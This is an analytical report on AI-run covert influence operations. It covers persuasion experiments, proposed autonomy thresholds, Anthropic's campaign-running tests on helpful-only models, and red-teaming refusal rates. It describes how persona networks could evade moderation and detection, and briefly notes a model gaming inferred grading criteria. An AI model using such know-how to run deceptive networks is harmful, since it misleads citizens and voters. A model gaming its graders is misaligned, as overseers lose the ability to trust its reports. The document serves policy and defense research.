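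Some of this picture is based on observation. The article cites deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs. It also cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect the text as training data. The central claims about swarms are projections, and the article acknowledges that the routes to democratic harm it describes depend on conditions such as whether platforms continue to reward engagement over authenticity.

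Later cases support some of the projections more than others. Operators have given models persistent memory and used them across several platforms. The evidence on coordination is mixed, because LKM varied its articles by audience but published them almost simultaneously. Claude adapted to individual posts in the 2025 case and to individual people in the MEK case, but Anthropic describes no operation that tested messages on the public and improved them on its own. The Bangladeshi operation had minimal oversight but no real orchestration. None of the nine cases in Anthropic's 2026 report clearly combines all the features of a swarm, although the separate features exist and the operators were not using the company's strongest models.

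Schroeder and colleagues want to make operations more expensive and easier to discover, but they do not expect any defense to stop swarms completely. They first propose that platforms continuously search live traffic for accounts whose coordination is statistically unlikely, with public audits of the results. This method looks at behavior, so nobody has to judge whether a post is true. But real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and a swarm could learn to imitate them.

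Platforms may also be unwilling to do this, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising. The NATO centre's experiment gives some grounds for suspecting this, because TikTok removed fake activity from posts the researchers reported, while similar activity remained on posts they did not report. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest commercial penalties, such as excluding platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such rules to punish platforms it disliked.

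Their second proposal is an optional "AI shield", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. Swarm operators could try to corrupt it by reporting genuine opponents as bots. A third proposal is to release AI agents into simulated social networks and see whether detectors catch them, so defenders can prepare for tactics nobody has used yet.

Finally, where manipulation gets through, defensive agents could post counterarguments clearly labeled with who sent them. Schroeder and colleagues consider this perhaps the most dangerous option and would allow it only under independent oversight, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself.

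## How an autonomy threshold for influence could be written

AI models can now beat champion debaters in written political arguments, but the experiments that showed this also suggest that persuasive skill would matter less to a covert network than the ability to run many accounts without staff. The debate results are therefore a weaker reason to bring back a threshold for persuasion than they may seem.

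### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, used as OpenAI had released it, moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale.

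Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training computation added only about 1.6 points. Gains in persuasion also came with some loss of accuracy. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

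*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. They offered the more skilled persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

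| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

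The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed. Without that limit, a model wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater typically wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across both people and models. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

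In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

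### From a conversation to a network

These are strong results for a single conversation, but a covert network would rarely get the same conditions. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and a typical political conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. A harbor resident can scroll past the retired ferry captain in a second. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck, because it was unclear whether people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

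Most people who encounter a persona network read its comments without replying. The 2025 experiments included people who only read a 200-word message, though they were paid to read it. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than the message, and conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive.

The experiment with slower models is the most relevant to persona networks. A captain persona that answered every neighbor within a second, with 300 words and a dozen statistics, would soon look like a machine. To pass as a person, it has to write at roughly the length and speed that removed the models' advantage. Participants rated the slower models as more human. The consultant would still get a persona that argues about as well as a coached debater. She could have hired a debater for that, so the larger change is that she could run two thousand such personas at once.

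Suppose one full-time worker can handle twenty personas. A network of two thousand would then need a hundred workers, and eight weeks of their work would cost £384,000 at £12 an hour, the basic rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary online persuaders. A model that ran the network alone would replace most of that bill with the cost of computing. The saving matters more to a consultant, who could never have afforded the workers, than to a government that already employs hundreds of commenters.

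Persistence matters for a similar reason. If most of a conversation's effect fades within months, an operator has to keep reaching the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. They also note that exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, so reach may matter more. A model that can maintain accounts for months would help with persistence, but it could still fail to find an audience.

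### The gap in OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework already has a Research Category for autonomy. OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model" without human direction, and gives a cyberattack as an example. OpenAI sets High thresholds only for its Tracked Categories, which don't include influence, so running two thousand personas for a year without help would not count as Long-range Autonomy. The definition does mention social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, but only as a step toward another threat.

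Adding influence to the definition of Long-range Autonomy would not be enough, because that category does not trigger safeguards against malicious users. If a model reaches the High level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, which is the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The consultant's model does what she asks, so guarding against her requires the safeguards for malicious users.

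In the 2023 beta, OpenAI gave a broader reason for tracking autonomy, writing that it lets people run "scaled misuse" that can adapt to changes in its environment and evade attempts to shut it down. A persona network that replaces its banned accounts and changes its behavior fits that description. But none of the beta's autonomy levels measured influence operations. A Medium model could rent a cloud server or complete a paid task on the freelance site Fiverr, while High and Critical concerned AI research and a model's ability to copy itself and survive. In April 2025, OpenAI split up the autonomy category and removed persuasion, which eliminated both of the framework's connections to influence.

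OpenAI has a chance to reconsider, because it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer considers the framework suited to the systems it is building. The company had found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither event involved influence, so the rewrite may well leave influence operations to the usage policies.

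### Proposals so far

Explicit proposals for a capability threshold on AI-run persona networks appear to be rare. The closest ones measure something else or address a related problem.

Schroeder and colleagues propose standardized persuasion tests and want developers to publish the scores before releasing a model, but they do not name a score that should delay the release. They expect human operators to keep steering AI swarms in the near term and the models to take over more of the control later. A threshold could track that change by measuring how much steering humans still do.

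The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* cites an assessment by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended reinstating persuasion as at least a Research Category. This would restore some of the lost testing, but the category would be built around persuasiveness.

Meta has written something closer to an autonomy threshold, but for fraud. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) summarizes Meta's 2025 framework, which includes a scenario where a model automates scams end to end. Meta links this scenario to the ability to autonomously complete whole tasks that require planning over many steps, using tools and understanding a user interface. Someone who befriends a victim online under a false name needs many of the same skills as the harbor consultant. Fraud is easier to measure, though, because a scam succeeds when the victim pays.

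### An illustrative threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is a useful starting point because it concerns scale. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that limit cyber operations, for instance by automating them from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. The following adaptation to influence is only an illustration, and no developer has adopted it:

> **High:** The model removes the main bottlenecks to scaling covert influence operations by running a large persona network from end to end, with little human direction, on platforms with reasonably strong moderation.

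Without figures, people would keep arguing about what "large", "little" and "reasonably strong" mean. The values below are also illustrative. A model would have to meet all six.

| Variable | Illustrative value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | The model creates the personas, writes, decides when each account acts, replies to real users, avoids detection and adapts to results | A person may still choose the cause and buy the accounts, since neither takes much labor |
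| Human input | After the first briefing, two hours a week for the whole network | A fixed total prevents human work from growing with the number of accounts |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Personas need time to become familiar, and the effect of a single contact fades |
| Number of accounts | 200 | At twenty accounts each, this would occupy about ten people |
| Survival | Half of the accounts are still active at the end, against defenses like those of a major platform | In the NATO centre's 2025 experiment, platforms removed about half of the cheap fake accounts within five weeks |
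| Outcome | Readers overestimate local support for the operator's view at least as much as when people run the same number of accounts | This measures false consensus and compares the model with human work |

The outcome is the hardest part to define. Changed votes would be the most relevant measure, but a researcher could hardly run a covert campaign in a real election to count them. Views and likes are easy to collect, but an operator can buy both. Under the draft, consenting participants would therefore read a simulated town forum and then estimate how many of their neighbors oppose the harbor. Someone might be misled about that number and still vote as he always intended, so the measure would show whether the deception changed people's beliefs, but not whether it changed their votes.

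OpenAI has already applied a threshold that depends on autonomy. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". It is therefore possible in practice to judge how much guidance a model needs, at least where success is as clear as a working exploit.

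OpenAI pairs each threshold with a risk. For High cyber capability, the main risk is that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI did not attach a number of victims to this risk. An equivalent for influence would be more operations than the platforms' investigators could handle, even if each might be ordinary. The framework would still require a plausible way for this to lead to severe harm, and the draft does not supply one.

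If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI might not have to withhold it for long, because the framework lets the company argue that its monitoring will catch malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. OpenAI already prefers monitoring for influence operations, but for a Tracked Category it must also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and decide what result is good enough. The threshold would therefore require OpenAI to show, before release, that its monitoring can catch these users in time.

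### Three cases

On the published facts, the 2025 Claude operation does not reach the draft threshold. Claude decided how more than 100 personas should respond to other people's posts, while the operator chose the personas' politics and found the clients. Claude therefore did most of the tasks listed in the draft, but the operation had too few accounts, and Anthropic did not publish how many hours the operator worked or how many accounts the platforms removed. There is also no evidence that readers misjudged public opinion.

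A model might have reached the threshold even if an operation that used it fell short. A threshold applies to what a model can do, and one operator with one set of software reveals only part of that. OpenAI treats even its own tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to draw them out. A developer that discovered such an operation would have good reason to test the model with 200 accounts and better software.

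A legitimate marketing agent could easily meet the draft's values for human input, duration and number of accounts. For example, a chain of 200 hotels might give an AI agent control of each hotel's account. The agent writes the posts, answers guests, chooses when to publish and learns which offers bring bookings, while a manager reads a weekly summary. The accounts survive because platforms have no reason to remove them. But each account carries its hotel's name, so guests don't mistake the accounts for 200 independent strangers, and the agent never has to hide that one company runs them all.

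The hotel agent is therefore not an influence operation, and its success would not show that the model can reach the threshold. It would still be a useful warning, because it would show that the model can manage many accounts for a long time, leaving only the question of whether it can make them look unrelated.

**A fully automated network.** The consultant enters one instruction, to turn the town against the harbor, and leaves for eight weeks. The model invents 200 residents, runs their accounts, drops arguments that get no response and keeps most of the accounts active. When she returns, townspeople think opposition is much more common than it is. The model has reached the threshold if the opposition looks at least as large as a human team could have made it look.

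If everything else went the same way but nobody in the town noticed the accounts, the model would fail on outcome. Some safety researchers might object to counting outcome, since a better-connected operator could give the same model an audience. OpenAI's High cyber threshold does not depend on damage done, which supports leaving outcome out. But a threshold without it might force a developer to delay a model that can run accounts but can't get anyone to notice them. A reasonable compromise would be to treat meeting the first five variables as a warning that requires further tests, and to require all six for the threshold itself.

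### Dual use and token approval

The abilities described in the draft are also useful to honest customers, so safeguards could restrict those customers too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. If a developer responded to the threshold by making its model refuse anything resembling a campaign, those groups would lose more than a company that can afford an advertising agency.

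Clumsy safeguards cause this problem more than the threshold does, and OpenAI already faces it in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers want the same skills. Besides using refusals and monitoring, OpenAI can, under its framework, limit a capability to users it has reason to trust. The hotel chain could qualify by showing that it runs its accounts openly. A village action group might find it harder to show that it can be trusted, so OpenAI would need a simple way for small groups to apply.

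Another objection is that a person may only appear to be in charge. An operator, or a developer with a release date to meet, could have someone click "approve" on every post and then describe the network as human-directed. At five seconds per post, one person could approve 2,000 posts in under three hours. Those approvals would hardly limit the network and would reveal little about who was making the decisions.

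The draft's limit on hours would not solve this. Three hours a day spent clicking to approve posts is far more than two hours a week, so the model would stay below the threshold. A better test would run the network twice, once with the person and once without. The hours of approval should not count as human direction if the results were much the same, but should count if the person had rejected a third of the posts and changed the plan every morning.

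The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the opposite problem with OpenAI's cyber threshold. Because the threshold refers to "automating", it could miss a model that greatly increases what people can do before it automates anything completely. In influence, a model that let one busy operator do the work of fifty would be dangerous well before she could leave for eight weeks. Under the 2023 beta, a model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it made operators substantially more productive on key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they needed. A lower level for influence could work the same way and count the accounts one person can run with the model's help.

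### Open-weight models

A threshold at OpenAI does not stop an operator who downloads a model from somewhere else. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open-weight model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) with a second model trained to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would change a person's mind most. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on the largest models.

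A threshold based on persuasiveness would therefore control very little. Orchestration may be harder to reproduce on a small model, because the model has to plan and keep track of many accounts for weeks, while the persuasion method only had to pick the best of a dozen replies. But this is a guess, and it could soon prove wrong. An operator could also use ordinary software for the schedules and records, as in the 2025 Claude operation, and leave the model with a series of small decisions.

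Thresholds are most valuable for developers that publish their models' weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cyber and biological misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw a model that customers are clearly misusing. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a change that can require new tests, and says those tests should account for how outsiders could retrain the model. An autonomy test before the weights are released could prevent a mistake that a later ban would not fix.

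OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. If a capable open-weight model could already run 200 personas, a threshold for influence would probably constrain OpenAI much less under this clause. Platforms could still use the test results to learn what kind of network to expect.

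### Noticing too late

A developer may also discover only afterward that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests on Astra and expert assessments, it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring another model, which broke into Hugging Face, because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not realized what the model could do. Both cases occurred even though cybersecurity had been a Tracked Category since 2023.

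Influence would probably be harder. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a firm designation, less than half the length of the eight-week test in the draft. Testers could speed up a simulation with only AI agents, but not one in which human participants gradually get to know the personas.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers some reassurance that people will notice cyber and biological misuse on a small scale before it happens on a large one. Investigators have exposed many small influence operations, but partly through mistakes, such as near-simultaneous publication, that a more capable model might avoid. Networks that hide well are also the least likely to appear in threat reports.

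A lower warning level would give developers more time. A model might reach it by running only 50 accounts for two weeks, with a person checking in every day. OpenAI already commits to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before it formally decides whether the model has. A two-week test would also fit more easily into the time before a release.

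## How models are tested for running influence campaigns

Since April 2026, Anthropic has tested whether new models can run an influence campaign from start to finish. The first models needed extensive human direction. In September, a newer model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for autonomous campaigns. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because AI simulated all the readers in the test.

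### The parts of a test

To test autonomy, a developer first needs a simulated platform. For the harbor town, this would be a program that imitates the local forum and a few social networks, with residents who reply and moderators who suspend suspicious accounts. The developer gives the model a campaign goal, such as turning the town against the harbor, and tools for opening accounts, posting and reading the response, so that it can run the campaign rather than just describe it.

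The developer also needs success criteria that it can check against a record of what the model did. A criterion like "ran a convincing campaign" is too vague. Anthropic's criteria have included posting at realistic times for a stated location and revising content in response to engagement data.

Finally, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, which receives less of the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A refusal is evidence that this training works, but testers learn nothing from it about what the model could do for a user who got past the training.

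### Two campaigns and seventy criteria

Anthropic's test, introduced in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, used two scenarios. In one, a user tells the model to fake a grassroots campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, the model must find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. The simulated platform included moderation and users who worked against the campaign. Anthropic scored each scenario on 70 criteria.

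The helpful-only Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria (59.5 percent) for voter suppression and about 29 (42.1 percent) for polarization. Anthropic judged that the model still needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps". It could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate content delivery or carry out social engineering at scale. Anthropic said external evaluators reached conclusions consistent with its own, but it gave no scores from them. The fully trained version completed almost none of either campaign because it generally refused at the start.

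An average over 70 criteria can overstate or understate how useful a model is to an operator. A campaign might meet 60 of them and still fail because all its accounts post within the same three minutes, a mistake that helped to expose the LKM network. A model that met only half might still be very useful to an operator who could do the rest.

Claude Opus 4.8 then scored higher, at 73.3 and 55.1 percent. Anthropic traced the gains to how the model dealt with suspensions and detection, and found a negligible difference in the quality of its content. A test of persuasive writing would therefore probably have rated Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview about equal. This is some of the best evidence for testing autonomy separately. Anthropic also softened its judgement slightly, writing that the model needed substantial direction for "many" steps, where in April it had written "most".

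### A harder test

In July 2026, Anthropic rebuilt the test for Claude Opus 5, with stronger simulated defenses and more demanding campaigns. A model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts. It could read replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through. The campaigns lasted several weeks and had three levels of difficulty, which differed in the number of personas, the platforms and the campaign's length. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

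All the scores below belong to helpful-only versions.

| Model | First test: voter suppression | First test: polarization | Rebuilt test: voter suppression | Rebuilt test: polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.0 of 32 | 24.0 of 32 |
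| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 18.5 of 32 | 22.0 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 24.0 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 23.5 of 32 | 26.0 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 29.5 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Opus 4.8 did much better at voter suppression than at polarization in the first test, but did better at polarization in the second, with 75 percent of the points against 66 percent for voter suppression. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the second test's new environment, criteria and way of averaging. A score of 24 is therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but by itself it is weak evidence of how close a model is to running a real campaign.

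Anthropic doesn't report, alongside its results, how a team of experienced human operators would score in the same simulation, so we can't tell whether Opus 5 outperformed professionals. Its score would put it ahead of a team that scored 20 but behind one that scored 31.

In July Anthropic considered Opus 5 "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Mythos 5.1, tested for its release in September, scored six points higher than Opus 5 on voter suppression and two and a half points higher on polarization, which was enough for Anthropic to change its judgement.

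### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic has defined two tiers for harmful manipulation, as the EU Code requires, and both depend on autonomy. According to the September system card, a model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change a person's beliefs over the long term without the person realizing it.

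Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic concluded that the model could run influence campaigns, but that nobody had established how well it would influence real people. It gave two reasons for not declaring the threshold crossed.

One reason was that the model had scored close to the maximum, so the test no longer clearly separated levels of ability near the threshold. But a near-maximum score only makes it hard to tell how far beyond the threshold the model might be. It is no reason to think the model is below it. The argument works only if the whole test is too easy, which would mean Anthropic had matched the wrong range of scores to Tier 2.

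The other reason, that Anthropic had used Claude to simulate the people, is better, because Tier 2 depends partly on whether people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last. The company had also used simulated people when it concluded that earlier models fell short, but it can consistently treat those results differently. A model that can't run a campaign in a simulation is unlikely to manage it on a real platform, whereas one that succeeds may have been helped by unrealistic readers.

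Anthropic doesn't explain in the card what the 10 percent limit is a percentage of. If it refers to labor, a network that would otherwise need a hundred people could keep nearly ten of them, whereas the illustrative threshold allows a total of two hours of human work a week.

### What the result triggered

Anthropic did not add a new safeguard in response to the September result. It wrote that it was continuing to improve its mitigations while developing a more realistic test, and that the fully trained model refused both campaigns.

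Part of the explanation is that Anthropic handles manipulation separately from the risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's thresholds, which trigger specific safeguards and security, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, the company assesses harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law.

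Anthropic handled uncertainty about biology differently. When Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it could not say with full confidence whether the underlying model could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treated the model as though it could and applied the corresponding protections. The classifiers listed among Fable 5's new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development, but not influence operations.

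The difference may be justified, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than any influence operation on record. But it means that when test results are inconclusive, Anthropic adds protection against weapons until it can rule the danger out, while for manipulation it relies on the protection it already has until it can confirm the danger.

### Refusals

That existing protection comes from training models to refuse, so the reliability of that training matters. An order to suppress votes is easy to recognize, but the real operators in Anthropic's threat reports often asked for ordinary-looking work, and Claude did much of it.

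Anthropic now tests such requests separately, using 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The simulated user's deceptive purpose becomes clear only gradually, and some of the requests look like routine editing or programming. Anthropic counts even partial help toward a harmful outcome as a failure. In one case Mythos 5.1 drew the line in roughly the right place, helping with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declining to produce the coordinated schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Across several subjects, however, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a refusal later in the conversation.

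The NATO centre in Riga also examined refusals. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The testers sent adversarial prompts to eight models and recorded the share of prompts that drew an answer that broke policy.

| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
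| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI, with its safety training removed | 80% | 74.5% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia call these figures vulnerability scores. They measure only how often each model complied, not how well it could run a campaign. A model that scored 80 percent might soon lose track of its personas and be a worse organizer than the one that scored 5.75 percent. The scores also concern false or forbidden content, which a persona network may not need.

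The last two rows of the table show that DeepSeek-R1, which still had its safety training, produced misinformation almost as often as the model whose safety training had been removed. The gap was much larger for harmful content, such as help with crimes. This is only suggestive, because the prompts and the models differ in other ways, but developers seem to have trained their models against criminal assistance much more consistently than against propaganda, and operators have many models to choose from that will write it.

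### Small models with political personas

Lukasz Olejnik tested whether an operator needs a large company's model. In TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories*, he describes giving small open-weight models political personas, such as conservative, socialist and animal rights advocate, and having an automated evaluator judge the text. The text stayed consistent with the personas' positions, and persona design affected the results more than the choice of model did. The text was more strongly and explicitly ideological in a back-and-forth discussion than in a first reply.

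A persona that grows more uniform as a thread continues is useful to an operator, who wants it to stay on message when a stranger argues with it. But the uniformity may also make the persona easier to detect, because real people concede a point, change the subject or get bored. Olejnik therefore advises investigators to read whole conversations instead of single posts.

He also concludes that fully automatic propaganda systems "are now possible". He describes a scale from a person who writes every post to a system in which people set only the objectives and rules, and argues that the technical parts for the automatic end already exist. His experiments support this for writing in character. They don't show that a model can keep hundreds of accounts active on a platform that is trying to remove them, which is where GoLaxy had trouble and where Anthropic's models were weakest in April. An automated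 evaluator can also miss the same errors as the model it judges, and accept a comment that a resident of the town would find odd.

Olejnik expects serious operators to avoid ChatGPT and Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic can detect and ban them, and he thinks the safety of such models gets too much attention. The two companies' threat reports show that operators do use both, but the reports cover only those who were caught. If those who weren't caught are avoiding ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's test will be most useful for forecasting what freely available models may be able to do later.

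### A week-long campaign by cooperating agents

Anthropic's test puts one model in charge of the campaign. An operator could instead divide the work among several agents, with one to find audiences, another to invent personas and a third to measure the response. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe such a system, which spread alarm about heart medication for seven days.

They report that it reached more than 85,000 people, that 347 authentic users repeated its claims, and that searches for "natural heart supplements" rose by 35 percent in the groups it targeted. It started with five personas and added another after finding that emotional posts did better than analytical ones. If these results are sound, they are stronger than anything in Anthropic's cards, because they include changes in what real people said and did.

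Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't say whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation. They also don't name the models, describe how they identified authentic users, or compare the searches made after the campaign with what would have happened without it. If the campaign was live, it deceived anxious people about their heart medicine, and one would expect a discussion of ethics. If it was simulated, the 347 users and their searches were simulated too. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia call the campaign a demonstrated capability, but without a description of the method, it is closer to an illustration of how such a system might work.

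Several agents don't necessarily work better than one. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the Opus 5 card, the review cited internal reports that Opus 5 could pass on its subagents' claims without checking them. In a campaign, a coordinating agent that did this might count forty accounts as active after the platform had suspended them.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated moderators in Anthropic's test can ban accounts and limit how often they post. Real platforms vary too much for one set of rules to capture, as the NATO centre found when it bought fake engagement on seven of them, and they change their methods without warning. A model that learns to avoid bans in the simulation has learned to avoid only the defenses Anthropic included, and may not avoid those on a real platform.

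The supply of accounts is similar. Requiring the model to find phone numbers was an improvement, but a simulation's designer still decides how hard those numbers are to get. Real operators have to buy them, and sellers may cheat them.

Time is harder to simulate. Each model runs 48 campaigns, with eight attempts at each of three levels in two scenarios. If each campaign took several weeks, Anthropic would have to run many at once and still wait weeks for the results, so the simulated campaigns presumably run much faster than real ones would. A compressed campaign can test whether a model keeps its notes in order, but not whether people remember what they were told two months earlier.

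The most serious gap is the lack of a human audience. Without testing people, nobody can tell whether simulated readers built on Claude raise or lower the score of the Claude model running the campaign. They could raise it by responding well to the same arguments the model tends to produce, or lower it by being harder to persuade than people are.

Another risk is that a model works toward a high score instead of doing the assigned task. Anthropic found some instances of this while reviewing Opus 5's training, in which the model tried to satisfy grading criteria it had inferred. Anthropic did not report this behavior in the influence test, but it could happen with a 32-point checklist.

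Some of the errors understate the danger. Anthropic reports the median of eight attempts, but a determined operator would keep the software that produced the best one. The test also gives little credit for a model and an operator working together, as they did in most of the operations that investigators have found.

### What would count as crossing a threshold

Tier 1 doesn't depend on real audiences, so a simulation may be enough to show whether a model meets it. Anthropic would need to list the infrastructure steps in a campaign and show that the model completed more than half of them without help. Mythos 5.1 very probably qualifies, because it scored around 90 percent on a test that includes obtaining accounts and recovering from bans. When Anthropic reported those scores, it didn't say separately whether the model met Tier 1.

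Testing for Tier 2 requires human participants. A developer could recruit a few hundred volunteers to use a simulated town forum for several weeks, after telling them that some of the other users might be fake. In some groups the model would run the fake residents, in others a human team would run the same number, and in the rest there would be none. Google has already tested more than 10,000 people in single conversations with Gemini, so a developer could recruit enough people. The main obstacles are the length of the experiment and the chance that volunteers who expect fake users will be more suspicious than ordinary residents.

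The model would cross Tier 2 if it ran the forum campaign with almost no human help, gained the trust of some volunteers, and changed beliefs in a way still measurable weeks later. It would cross the illustrative threshold if it met the other five conditions and volunteers overestimated opposition to the harbor at least as much as they did with the human team.

A model could pass one of these and fail the other. For example, if it runs 200 personas that never befriend anyone, volunteers who scroll past them might still conclude that the whole town hates the harbor. On a strict reading, the model would miss Tier 2 because it had built no relationships and exploited nobody's trust in a particular persona, even though it had manufactured a false consensus. Anthropic could close this gap by letting either result count.

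## Whether influence operations can reach catastrophic scale

No known influence operation clearly meets all five criteria that OpenAI uses to choose its Tracked Categories. The nearest candidate is the Myanmar military's campaign against the Rohingya minority, which accompanied the killing of thousands of people, but the military ran it without AI. An autonomy threshold belongs in OpenAI's framework only if a network run by a model could do damage on a similar scale. Skeptics doubt that it could, because the content it produces may not reach people, the people it reaches may not be persuaded, and persuading them may not lead to mass harm.

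### More content, but not more readers

In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make influence operations easier to scale and harder to detect. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared such expectations with nine operations documented by the analytics company Graphika and others. They found that AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but quality stayed low and few real people engaged with it. CopyCop, an operation linked to Russia, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its articles sometimes contained AI prompts that operators had forgotten to remove. A network probably based in China reworked stories from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, but published some of them with CGTN's logo still on the picture.

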